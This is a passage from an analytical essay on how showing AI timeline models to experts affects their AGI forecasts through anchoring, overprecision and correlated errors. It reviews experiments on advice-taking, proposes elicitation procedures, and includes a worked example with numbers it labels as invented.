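That is more than twice the spread of either model. If a survey shows her only the first model and she adopts its range, she leaves out most of the uncertainty she would have had after seeing both. The next table gives the probability under the mixture that the date falls inside her stated range, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| What she states as her 80% range | Width | Actual probability |
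|---|---|---|
| The first model's range | 10 years | 40% |
| A range of the same width around the average of the two medians | 10 years | 28% |
| The mixture's range | 22 years | 80% |

(A bell curve puts some of the earlier model's probability in years that have already passed, so the percentages are only illustrative.)

When two models disagree, the worst way to combine their forecasts is to average the medians without widening the range, because neither model predicts that AGI will arrive near the midpoint. An expert who moves her median partway toward a model's could make the same mistake if she doesn't also widen her range.

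Real timeline models can give very different dates. In the AI Futures Model, for instance, changing a disputed parameter can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters shown only one setting would not see this 21-year difference.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An expert can also become too certain by treating a model as independent of her own forecast. Suppose her estimate and the model's each have an error with a standard deviation of 8 years. Both rely on METR's time horizons, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If she averages the two dates:

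actual standard deviation = 8 × √((1 + 0.8) / 2) = 7.6 years
standard deviation if the errors were independent = 8 × √(1/2) = 5.7 years

The model has barely reduced the forecaster's uncertainty, but she thinks it has removed almost a third of it. If the errors follow a bell curve, her 80% range will be 14.5 years wide when it should be 19.5, and it will contain the true date about 66% of the time.

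A forecaster who treats related sources as independent becomes more overconfident as she consults more of them. She might average a structural model's date, its builder's personal median, a crowd forecast and a language model's answer based on the other three. If the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 8 years and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 7.4 years. If she assumed independence, she would calculate 4 years, and her 80% range would contain the true date only about half the time.

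The experimental evidence that a displayed model makes forecasters overconfident is indirect. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, cite research from 1994 in which extra information raised people's confidence in their forecasts by more than its value justified. That is consistent with people counting the same evidence twice, but they may simply feel surer when they have more to read.

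### Agreement between the expert and the model

A forecaster may feel more certain when a model's date is close to her own, and up to a point she should. Suppose her error and the model's are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Her unaided 80% range extends 12.8 years either side of her median. If the model gives exactly the same date as her median, that range has a 93% chance of containing the true date, so she can narrow her 80% range to 9 years either side.

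When the model's date is 20 years from a forecaster's, her original range has only a 65% chance of containing the truth, and she should move her median 10 years toward the model. If she narrows her range whenever the model agrees with her but ignores the model whenever it disagrees, her ranges will contain the truth about 80% of the time when it agrees and much less often when it disagrees. Her ranges will be too narrow overall, even though narrowing them after agreement was reasonable.

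Goodwin and colleagues review research finding that people tend to discount information that conflicts with the rest of what they have. In Abeliuk's trial, though, agreement had only a small effect. Forecasters gave a model 0.06 more weight when it confirmed their view. If a forecaster was at 70% and the model was at 85%, that extra weight would move the forecast about one percentage point further toward certainty.

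Those volunteers gave more weight to forecasts further from their own, so they did not simply dismiss disagreement. The trial recorded probabilities for fixed answers, so it cannot show whether an expert narrows her range of dates after a model agrees with her.

### How people respond to points, intervals and scenarios

If people give narrow ranges because they adjust too little from an anchor, showing them a number should make their ranges narrower. Block and Harper tested this by giving some people another participant's point estimates. These people shifted their ranges toward the estimates, but they were no more overconfident than people who had seen no estimate.

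This is the best evidence against the idea that any displayed date makes forecasters overprecise. But it is limited as evidence about timeline surveys, because the participants had little reason to think another participant's guess was accurate. An expert who trusts a model may respond differently.

If the anchoring explanation is right, people who write down their own best guess first should also give narrower ranges, but most studies find that they give wider ones. In *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011) list five studies that found wider ranges and two that support the anchoring explanation. They then asked 307 psychology students for 80% ranges on questions about Australian football and general knowledge. Students who gave a best guess first gave wider ranges on both subjects, whether or not they knew much about them.

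Bruza and colleagues conclude that less knowledgeable people widened their ranges more. This was true for general knowledge, where typical ranges grew by 69% among less knowledgeable students and 38% among the others. On football, less knowledgeable students added more width in absolute terms, but their ranges grew by a smaller proportion, 60% compared with 80% for those who knew more. Standard statistical tests found no difference between the groups on either subject, though a test the researchers designed did. The study does not establish that experts respond differently, and few of its participants were experts.

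Showing an interval with a model's forecast seems to make people at least as willing to follow it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own forecasts and an advisor's, on questions such as deaths from COVID-19 by a future date. In all but one of the studies, people were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always significant. It made no difference whether the interval was 75% or 95%. An organizer therefore need not hide a model's uncertainty to keep people willing to follow its forecast, but people may follow the forecast without adopting that uncertainty.

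People who can edit a forecast interval may make it worse. *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice* reports two experiments in which people received interval forecasts from software and could change them. Those who distrusted the forecasts tended to narrow the intervals, which made the intervals less well calibrated. This is surprising, because distrusting a forecast should usually make someone less certain about the outcome. These participants may have seen a wide interval as a sign of a poor forecast. People trusted the intervals more when the software explained them or labeled the ends "best case" and "worst case", but adding a point forecast did not change their trust.

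Scenarios, which are stories about how the future might unfold, can make forecasters more confident, even though they seem like a natural way to make people consider a wider range of outcomes. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayım and Gönül, 2013), participants saw past data and a model's forecast, with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Goodwin and colleagues report that the scenarios made participants more confident in their forecasts, and describe a 1987 experiment in which optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios raised confidence without improving accuracy.

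In their own experiment, Goodwin and colleagues asked 68 business students to forecast demand for six products from charts of the past 20 weeks. Some students also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either a weak or a strong version. The students estimated the probability that demand would fall within 5% of their point forecast. The researchers then calculated the standard deviation implied by each estimate and compared it with the true one, which they knew because they had generated the data.

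The averages below come from subtracting the reported bias from the true standard deviation.

| | True value 12.5 | True value 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Students without scenarios | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Students with weak scenarios | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Students with strong scenarios | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Forecasting software | 13.1 | 27.7 |

Only 6 of the students' 408 implied estimates were too high. An implied standard deviation of 5 corresponds to roughly 79% confidence that demand would be within 5% of a forecast of 125. Even with a perfect point forecast, the true probability was 38% for the less variable products and 20% for the others.

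The scenarios made no significant difference to these estimates, but they raised the average error of the point forecasts from 16.9 units to about 24. Students who read scenarios were therefore about as confident as those who didn't, even though their forecasts were less accurate. They seem to have focused on whichever scenario matched the latest point on the chart and discounted the other. An expert who reads about both fast and slow AI progress just after a new model has broken a record might do the same.

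The students hardly responded to how much the data varied. An earlier experiment with 350 MBA students, *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, similarly found that ranges depended heavily on the trend but too little on the randomness around it. Goodwin and colleagues explain that people imagined the steepest and shallowest slopes the series might follow and used those to set the ends of their ranges. Someone who did this with METR's chart might get a range by trying slightly faster and slower doubling times. That range would leave out the measurement error in the latest horizon and the uncertainty about which horizon corresponds to AGI.

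### When a model makes the range wider

An overprecise expert could benefit from seeing a model with a wide distribution. Suppose her median is 2045 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and the model has the same median with a standard deviation of 15 years. How her forecast changes depends on how she interprets the model's uncertainty.

If she treats the model as an independent but less accurate estimate of the date, combining the two reduces her standard deviation slightly, to 4.7 years. But the model might include uncertainty that she had overlooked, such as how much computation AGI requires. If she then gives the model's distribution a 20% weight in a mixture, her standard deviation rises:

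√(0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 15²) = 8.1 years

The second interpretation is more reasonable when the model's range is wider because its builders considered more ways they could be wrong. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder, for example, extends to 2070, while Kokotajlo's ends in 2030. A forecaster with a range like Kokotajlo's could learn from Lifland's reasons for allowing a much later date, even if she keeps her median.

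In Goodwin and colleagues' experiment, the students did not see the software's intervals, but copying them would have removed most of their overprecision. The software's intervals implied standard deviations close to the true values, while those implied by the students' intervals were too low by more than half. People might not copy a model's intervals in practice, since distrustful users edited the intervals in the trust experiments.

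Opposing scenarios may also push forecasts apart. In two experiments on product demand and a stock index, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) found that people made more extreme best-case and worst-case forecasts after seeing the opposite scenario as well. If an expert used those forecasts as the ends of her range, the range would be wider. But a best-case forecast assumes the best-case scenario happens, so it may not be a good guide to the 10% or 90% point of her overall forecast.

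Showing forecasters a model's range reduces their overconfidence only if the range is wide enough. The software in the demand experiment used simple, stable data, which timeline models lack. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup that its builders accepted three months later. Experts who had copied that model's range would have been overprecise too.

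### Checking coverage on AI forecasts

Nobody can calculate coverage for AGI dates yet, and checking a range before its last year has passed would be as one-sided as other early scoring. The AI Futures Project's forecasters will face a small test sooner, since their three 10th-percentile dates for an Automated Coder all fall in the first half of 2027. These dates will not provide independent tests, because the same event will decide all three.

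The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, including four about AI achievements. These four allow a rough check of forecasters' 80% ranges. If the published probabilities are for results at least as high, or as early, as those that occurred, a probability below 10% means the outcome fell outside the group's 80% range. The superforecasters' probability was below 10% on three of the four questions, and the experts' was below 10% on one.

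A calibrated forecaster would miss at least three of four independent questions less than 3% of the time, but these questions were not independent. All the misses were in the same direction, so the superforecasters' medians may have been too low even if their ranges were reasonably wide. Only the Mathematical Olympiad question was about a date.

Even all 38 resolved questions would give an imprecise answer, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges would usually contain between 67% and 93% of the outcomes if the questions were independent. The tournament also did not randomly assign people to see a model, so its data cannot show whether seeing one narrowed their ranges. To test that on AI questions, an organizer would need to collect full ranges from people who saw a model and people who did not, on dozens of milestones likely to resolve within a few years.

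## Corrections made while the forecast is elicited

An organizer can try to prevent anchoring and overprecision by changing what experts see and do before they submit a forecast. The table ranks the main corrections by how well the evidence supports them, giving more weight to evidence that a correction makes forecasts more accurate than to evidence that it makes people follow a model less. "Argument only" means the case for a correction rests on reasoning, not on a trial.

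| Correction | Error it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short training in probability and models | Misjudged probabilities and misplaced trust | Large gain in one randomized forecasting trial |
| Estimating before seeing the model | Anchoring | Less reliance on bad advice, mixed results on accuracy |
| Warning when the model may be wrong | Over-reliance | One experiment, with a gain only where the warning applied |
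| Delays and prompts to think | Over-reliance | Less reliance on bad advice, no overall gain |
| Asking for inputs, not showing a date | Anchoring | Good results in retail |
| Spreading probability over all dates | Overprecision | Promising outside AI |
| Structured rounds of discussion | Missed evidence | No clear gain over averaging |
| Arguing the opposite case | One-sided reasoning | Weak and indirect |
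| Showing several models | Overprecision | Argument only |
| Showing the model's past record | Misplaced trust | Can cause under-use |
| Asking in both question formats | Format effects | Argument only |
| Giving bounds before a best guess | Overprecision | Most studies point the other way |
| Letting forecasters adjust the model | Distrust of the model | Failed in the 2019 trial |

No known trial has tested any of these corrections on AI experts who were shown a model's predicted date. Some AI surveys and tournaments have used similar methods, but not in a way that shows whether the methods improved timeline forecasts.

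### Half an hour of training

The largest measured gain comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's 2019 trial. Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned SAGE's users either to about 30 minutes of training or to a control group that read popular articles about forecasting with no tips on accuracy. The training, which users took once in their second active week, was a cartoon story that taught probability, explained how each model worked and discussed how to avoid trusting a model too much or too little.

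After the training, the trained forecasters were more accurate than the control group by 0.56 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average trained forecaster would have done better than about 71% of the control group. The researchers also compared the groups' accuracy before the training to check whether the trained group was already better.

The gain from training looks far larger than the 0.012 standard deviation difference between the average scores of people who saw a model and people who saw only a chart. The two figures may not be comparable, because the paper does not explain which standard deviation it used for the training result. Forecasters' averages over many questions vary less than their scores on single questions, so dividing by the spread of the averages would make the same gain look larger.

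The trial also can't separate the effects of the lessons on probability from those of the lessons on models, so it does not show that training reduces anchoring. People who saw an animated version were more accurate than those who saw a static one. The animated group also attempted about 5% more questions, so some of the benefit may have come from greater effort.

AI experts probably know more about models than SAGE's paid online workers did, but may have had no more practice at stating probabilities. Half an hour of training would take up little of a standing panel's time. An organizer who wants to measure the effect of a model display should train everyone, including those who will not see it.

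### Estimating before seeing the model

If an expert records a full forecast before seeing the model's date, seeing that date could not have influenced her first forecast. The organizer can then calculate how much weight her revised forecast gives the model, and can average her first forecast with the model's if that turns out to be more accurate than her revision.

The most detailed test with professionals is *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-ray images for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw an AI's confidence in every finding from the start, with a red flag on any finding at 60% or above. The other eight made provisional diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's output. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first.

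The flag provides a fairly clean test of anchoring because it added no information to the confidence figure beside it. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 20% of the findings just below the 60% threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. For radiologists who diagnosed first, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They revised so few diagnoses that most of their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is therefore a rough estimate of how much the flag anchored the radiologists who saw everything at once.

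Diagnosing first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. They were right 90% of the time, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings with the clearest answers, they did better when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but slightly worse when it was right (94% compared with 96%). The study was too small to detect minor differences in accuracy.

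The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. This suggests an objection to the method, which is that people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found similar stubbornness among students who estimated the calories in various foods and then saw five other people's estimates. The students kept their first estimate in 52.5% of cases. Seeing the other estimates reduced their average error from 91.2 calories to 76.2, but averaging all six estimates would have reduced it to 55.2.

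Writing down the first estimate does not seem to have caused the stubbornness. In a second study, students saw six other people's estimates without first giving their own, and their average error was 76.0, compared with 76.2 in the first study. The comparison is rough because the two studies involved different students. Students who saw the estimates but not the name of the food had errors of about 66 in both studies, so knowing the name was apparently enough for people to form an opinion and favor it. This suggests that an AI expert will have an opinion about AGI whether or not they are asked for it before seeing the model's prediction.

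Experiments that compared the two orders support estimating before seeing advice. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found in five studies that people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, so fewer of their estimates were close to it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who decided first were more accurate, were less influenced by bad advice, and did not push away from good advice. Advice in either order was better than none.

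The radiologists, by contrast, agreed with the AI more when they saw its output first. This may be because a radiologist has to accept or reject a flag, whereas someone estimating a number can show independence by choosing one slightly different from the AI's. Timeline forecasts are numbers, so seeing the model's prediction first might make some experts deliberately avoid its date.

The main drawback of having experts forecast before they see a model's prediction is that they may use good advice too little. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites research in which experts who decided first made less use of AI advice even when the AI was more accurate. This does not always happen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, people gave an AI's predictions a weight of about 0.44 to 0.51 alongside their own independent estimates. No model has been shown to be better than experts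 at forecasting AGI dates, so some under-use is reasonable in exchange for an estimate that isn't anchored to the displayed prediction.

### Delays and prompts to think

Asking for an estimate first is one of several ways to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared it with a 30-second wait and with a button people had to click to see the AI's suggestion. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table gives the share of ingredients they identified correctly.

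| Questions | AI shown at once | AI with a prompt to think | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| AI wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| AI right (approximate) | 72% | 67% | 40% |

The last row can be calculated from the other two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The prompts more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong, but they seem to have led people to give somewhat fewer correct answers when it was right. At these rates, prompts improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

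That condition may well hold for AGI dates. Published models give dates decades apart, so many of them must be far from the truth. But the calculation does not apply directly, because a date can be slightly wrong and a forecaster can move partway toward it.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three prompts. Participants rated the prompted versions as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). On questions the AI got wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, which is mildly encouraging for expert panels.

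The evidence on extra time alone is weaker. In an experiment with only 47 participants, Rastogi and colleagues raised the time for each prediction from 10 to 25 seconds, and the share of people who disagreed with deliberately reversed predictions rose from 48% to 67%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI also appeared to influence people more when they were under time pressure. An expert with a week to answer a survey is under much less pressure, so an enforced delay might accomplish little unless she uses it to look for evidence.

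Collins observes that in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, whatever made people follow fewer of the model's wrong predictions also made them follow fewer of its right ones. Prompting people to think is therefore most useful if it also helps them tell when the model is wrong.

### What to show instead of a single date

A warning about when a model tends to fail can help in this way. In that second experiment, some workers had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. On low-confidence predictions that were wrong, these workers were right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the 36.4% for workers who always had 18 seconds. Another group had the same timing but also learned whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and they were right 43.8% of the time.

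Workers who never saw the AI were right on 61.8% of these questions, so the warning recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a bad prediction. The warning did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions. No group received it without the unequal timing, so the experiment does not show how well a warning works alone.

A timeline display could warn experts about known weaknesses of the calculation, for example that time horizons beyond a certain length are unreliable or that the projection assumes spending will keep growing. Experts can then consider how much each weakness matters. Writing these warnings takes care and an understanding of the model, and even its builders may not recognize every weakness.

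**A model's past record** is also useful, but showing it can make people abandon a model that forecasts better than they do, as it did in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. Experts may be justified in giving less weight to an AI timeline model with a poor record. The organizer should present the errors in both directions, along with the question and date of each forecast, so that an expert doesn't mistake a sensible revision for a failure.

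**Showing several models** lets experts see disagreement that a single model's range leaves out, but it may not increase the models' total influence much. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite earlier research in which people gave others' opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight of them. If experts treat models the same way, that would limit the damage when several models rely on the same data, but it would waste information when the models' errors are independent.

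An expert could also favor whichever model is closest to her own view. Showing a combined distribution beside the separate models would make this less likely, though someone has to choose the weights. Letting experts choose a model could make them more willing to accept its forecast, as it did for people in laboratory research cited in *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook. But offering this choice did not help SAGE's users on questions with charts.

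**Asking for the model's inputs** avoids showing the expert a date. She states, for instance, how fast she expects time horizons to double and which horizon she thinks AGI requires, and the model calculates a date from her answers. The organizer should leave the input boxes empty, because default values could become anchors too. If the expert sees the calculated date before she has finished, she may adjust her inputs to get the date she wants.

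*Human judgment* describes a retail version from a 2023 study by Brau and colleagues, in which forecasters only marked when a special event, such as a promotion, would occur, and an algorithm estimated its effect on sales. The method worked well on a large scale. But retailers have records of many past promotions, while there are no past arrivals of AGI from which to estimate how its timing depends on spending or time horizons.

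In an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies, discussed in the same chapter, people's small adjustments to a statistical forecast tended to make it worse, while their larger ones tended to improve it. The larger changes probably reflected facts the model lacked. This supports asking an expert which fact or input she disagrees with before she changes a model's date, though small changes to an AGI forecast may be more sensible than small changes to a weekly sales forecast.

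Experts should give a direct forecast as well as their inputs to the model. In Hadshar's analysis, the superforecasters seemed to doubt the model, which their inputs alone would not have revealed.

### Asking for the whole range of dates

To reduce overprecision, the organizer can use a form that divides all possible dates into periods and ask the expert to give each period a probability, totaling 100%. Haran and colleagues proposed this approach in 2010. It makes the expert consider very early and very late dates before ruling them out, and the organizer can calculate her 80% range from the answers. *Human judgment* calls the results promising in a field where overprecision has been hard to remove.

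The periods have to cover every possible outcome, including "after 2100" and "never". Where the scale ends can also affect forecasts. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, ran seven studies with 5,279 participants. In most of them, people were less likely to adjust beyond a given distance from an anchor when that distance was closer to the maximum the researchers allowed. The year 2045 could therefore feel more extreme on a date scale that stops in 2050 than on one that runs to 2150.

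People may also spread their probability too evenly across the periods, so a form with many short periods before 2035 could produce earlier forecasts. An organizer can check for this by randomly assigning experts to forms with different periods. Asking for probabilities by period takes longer than asking for one year, and seven periods are probably enough for most questions.

Asking for low and high bounds before a best guess has less support. It is meant to stop people from anchoring on that guess, but most of the studies that Bruza and colleagues list found wider ranges when people gave the guess first. Asking for each bound in a separate question has better support, since it raised coverage in the study that Mandelkern cites.

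An expert who sees a model's prediction should fill in the whole probability distribution again. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish between revising a best guess and revising the probabilities around it, and note that much of the research on advice covers only the best guess. If the expert gives only a new median, the organizer cannot tell whether seeing the prediction made the expert overconfident.

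Asking each expert in both question formats could expose another inconsistency. She would give probabilities for fixed years and the year by which the milestone is 50% likely, then resolve any conflict between the two answers. The AI Impacts surveys give each person only one format, so they cannot show how someone would do this. A reconciled answer is more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Her first answer could also anchor her second, so the organizer should randomize the order of the formats.

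### Discussion and opposing arguments

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a structured way for experts to exchange evidence. Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence. The group then sees everyone's anonymous answers and discusses why they differ, which lets the experts clear up misunderstandings about the question and share evidence that only some of them know. They do not have to agree. Each expert then privately submits a second estimate, and the organizer averages these.

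The strongest reason for doubt is that averaging forecasts without discussion already works well. *Human judgment* concludes that it is unclear whether the Delphi method, an older procedure with structured rounds, improves on simple averaging, and recommends that people forecast independently. IDEA also averages forecasts, so its rounds have to improve the individual estimates enough to justify the extra time. The closest precedent on AI questions is the 2022 tournament, in which forecasters worked in teams.

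Discussion can also spread an anchor. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who have thought carefully about a decision are more likely to reveal their view when they ask for advice, which compromises the adviser's independence. An organizer can prevent this by collecting everyone's private estimate before discussion begins.

Experts working alone can also write down why their own forecast or the model's might be wrong. This targets the process that Strack and Mussweiler described, in which seeing a number brings to mind facts that support it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that making people consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced over-reliance. But it appears to describe the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, whose three prompts did not ask for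 counterarguments, so it is weak evidence that writing them down helps.

Experts who argue only against the model may trust it too little, so they should also consider why their own forecast could be too early or too late. Even then, they may remain overconfident, since the students in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment read optimistic and pessimistic scenarios and were still far too confident.

### One question taken through the procedure

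Suppose an organizer asks 120 AI experts when an AI system will first complete 80% of a fixed set of month-long software projects to a professional standard. All numbers in this example are invented.

Every expert takes the same training and reads the same definition of the milestone. The builders of three timeline models calculate dates for the same milestone. Each expert lists the timeline models she already knows, then divides 100% probability among seven periods. She also gives the year by which she thinks the milestone is 50% likely. One expert answers 2033, but her probabilities imply a median in mid-2036. When the form flags the conflict, she keeps the probabilities.

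The organizer randomly assigns 60 experts to see the models and 60 not to. The display shows each model's range, main inputs, past record and known weaknesses, along with a combined distribution whose median is mid-2031. Both groups wait a day, write one reason their forecasts might be too early and one reason they might be too late, and then fill in all the probabilities again. The group that doesn't see the models also repeats its forecasts, because people may change their minds on a second look even without new information. Nobody discusses the question until both groups have finished.

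The expert with the median in mid-2036 is in the group that sees the models.

| Period | Before the display | After the display |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 5% | 7% |
| 2029–2030 | 10% | 16% |
| 2031–2033 | 20% | 20% |
| 2034–2037 | 25% | 23% |
| 2038–2045 | 20% | 17% |
| 2046–2060 | 10% | 9% |
| After 2060 or never | 10% | 8% |

Her median moves to early 2035, closing about 1.2 years of the 5-year gap with the combined model, so her weight on that model is 0.24. Her 80% range narrows from 31 years to 28. Readers can tell how much of this change she would have made without the display from the group averages, but not from her answers.

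| Average change | Saw the models | Did not see them | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0 years earlier | 0.5 years earlier | 1.5 years earlier |
| Width of 80% range | 5 years narrower | 1 year narrower | 4 years narrower |

If the average gap was also 5 years, the experts who saw the models appear to have given them a weight of 0.40, or 0.30 after subtracting the change in the comparison group. If individual changes in the median have a standard deviation of 4 years, the 95% interval for the display's effect is about 0.1 to 2.9 years.

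These figures measure how much the display influenced the forecasts, not whether it made them more accurate. To test accuracy, the organizer would repeat the procedure on dozens of milestones likely to resolve within a few years. As they resolve, she would compare the accuracy of the aided forecasts with that of the comparison group's second forecasts, the models' forecasts alone, and a simple average of each expert's first forecast and the models' combined forecast.

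A standing panel can also measure how the effect changes with repeated use, using the design that Wang and Baiocchi recommend. In the second year, the organizer splits each group of 60 in half and switches one half to the other condition.

| Year one | Year two | Change in median since the first forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No models | No models | 0.5 years earlier |
| No models | Models | 2.0 years earlier |
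| Models | Models | 1.4 years earlier |
| Models | No models | 0.9 years earlier |

Experts who see the model predictions for the first time predict dates 1.5 years earlier than experts who never see them. The effect falls to 0.9 years for those who see them a second time. Experts who no longer see the model predictions still predict dates 0.4 years earlier than those who never did, so their new forecasts are not fully unaided.

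Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and that one participant's seeing it does not affect another's decisions. A timeline panel could easily break both assumptions, because builders update their models and AI experts talk to each other. The organizer would need to show the year-one version again or test the update on a separate group. With 30 experts in each group, the difference between any two groups would be uncertain by about 2 years either way, so separating these effects would take a much larger panel or many questions per expert.

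## When every forecaster sees the same number

Experts usually make their own forecasts more accurate by moving them toward a good model's prediction. If everyone on a panel does this, the panel's average can become less accurate, because the forecasts all share the model's error and averaging cannot remove it. The weight on the model's prediction that makes one expert most accurate can therefore be far too high for a whole panel to use.

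### One error in every answer

Suppose N experts see a model's date, and each keeps a weight of α on her own unaided forecast. The errors in the unaided forecasts are independent and have variance σ². The model's error is independent of theirs and has variance τ². Then

average final forecast = α × average unaided forecast + (1 − α) × model output

Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N, but it does nothing to the model's error, which is the same in every forecast. The variance of the group's error is therefore

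α²σ²/N + (1 − α)²τ²

Take 20 experts, with both standard deviations at 8 years. The best model weight for an individual is 0.5, which cuts her typical error from 8 years to 5.7. The panel's typical error moves the other way:

unaided: √(64/20) = 1.8 years
everyone gives the model 0.5: √(0.25 × 64/20 + 0.25 × 64) = 4.1 years

Adding more experts would hardly help, since even a panel of a million would be wrong by 4 years, half the model's typical error. The 20-person panel does best when it treats the model as a 21st forecaster and gives it a weight of 1/21, but this barely improves on leaving the model out. Any weight above 0.095 is worse than leaving it out. At 0.14, the average weight among SAGE's volunteers, the panel's error would rise slightly, to 1.9 years.

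The panel would also look more certain. With a model weight of 0.5, the standard deviation of the experts' answers falls from 8 years to 4. An organizer who used that spread to estimate the standard error of the average would get 4/√20, or 0.9 years, when the real figure is 4.1.

### Errors the experts already share

Independent errors are a generous assumption for AI experts, who read the same papers and know the same METR chart. In the 2022 tournament, the experts and the superforecasters both gave low probabilities to all four AI achievements that then happened. Suppose each expert's error has a part that everyone shares, with a standard deviation of 6 years, in addition to her own 8. Her total error is then √(36 + 64), or 10 years, and the best model weight for her is 100/(100 + 64) = 0.61. For the panel:

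unaided: √(36 + 64/20) = 6.3 years
everyone gives the model 0.61: √(0.39² × 39.2 + 0.61² × 64) = 5.5 years

Showing forecasters the model's prediction now helps because it reduces an error that averaging their forecasts could not remove. A weight of 0.61 is still too high for the panel, whose best weight is 0.38. A weight of 0.14 would be too low by about the same amount and would give the same error, 5.5 years.

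The model may share the experts' error, for instance if its builders used the same evidence. The last row of the table shows the case where the 6-year shared error is part of the model's 8-year error.

| Who shares an error | Unaided panel | Everyone uses the best individual weight | Model added once, at the best weight for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.8 years | 4.1 years (weight 0.50) | 1.7 years (weight 0.05) |
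| The experts | 6.3 years | 5.5 years (weight 0.61) | 4.9 years (weight 0.38) |
| The experts and the model | 6.3 years | 7.1 years (weight 0.70) | 6.2 years (weight 0.10) |

In the last case, the panel's error rises from 6.3 years to 7.1, but no expert would have reason to complain about the display because each expert's own error falls from 10 years to 7.4.

If the model's error is independent of the experts' errors, showing this panel the model's forecast starts to help once the experts' shared error exceeds about 4.8 years. At that point, the correlation between two experts' errors is 0.26. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites research that typically puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, mostly below that threshold. The correlation is probably higher for AGI dates, but nobody can measure it until AGI arrives.

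### What happened in real crowds

Abeliuk and colleagues found that forecasts by SAGE volunteers who saw a model's predictions had 29% less variance than forecasts by people who had not seen them. On the question about the South Korean won, both groups started with similar forecasts. As the deadline approached, people without the model moved toward the correct answer, while those with it stayed closer to the model's prediction.

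One question is weak evidence, and convergence isn't always harmful, since a crowd that converges on a good forecast becomes more accurate. In SAGE's later trial, people who could see models produced somewhat better combined forecasts than people who could not, though the difference may have been due to chance.

Stronger evidence of harm comes from forecasts of company earnings. Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business describes a study by Da and Huang of 2,516 users of Estimize, a website that collects these forecasts. The users' consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when they could not see each other's estimates, and 57% of the time when they could. Looking at more public information made individual users more accurate but the consensus less accurate, because the average then included less of what each person privately knew. Estimize stopped showing users each other's estimates in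 2015.

Estimize users saw numbers that came from the same crowd, so the display added little new evidence, whereas a timeline model can add some. The study's findings therefore apply better to showing experts their panel's running median than to showing them a model's predictions.

### Several language models may count as one

Experts who consult different language models may still see forecasts with similar errors. Spiro compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The average was about the same (0.78) after Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

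A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent sources. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to a 1965 work by Kish. For k models:

effective sources = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3, which is what this formula approaches as the number of models grows without limit.

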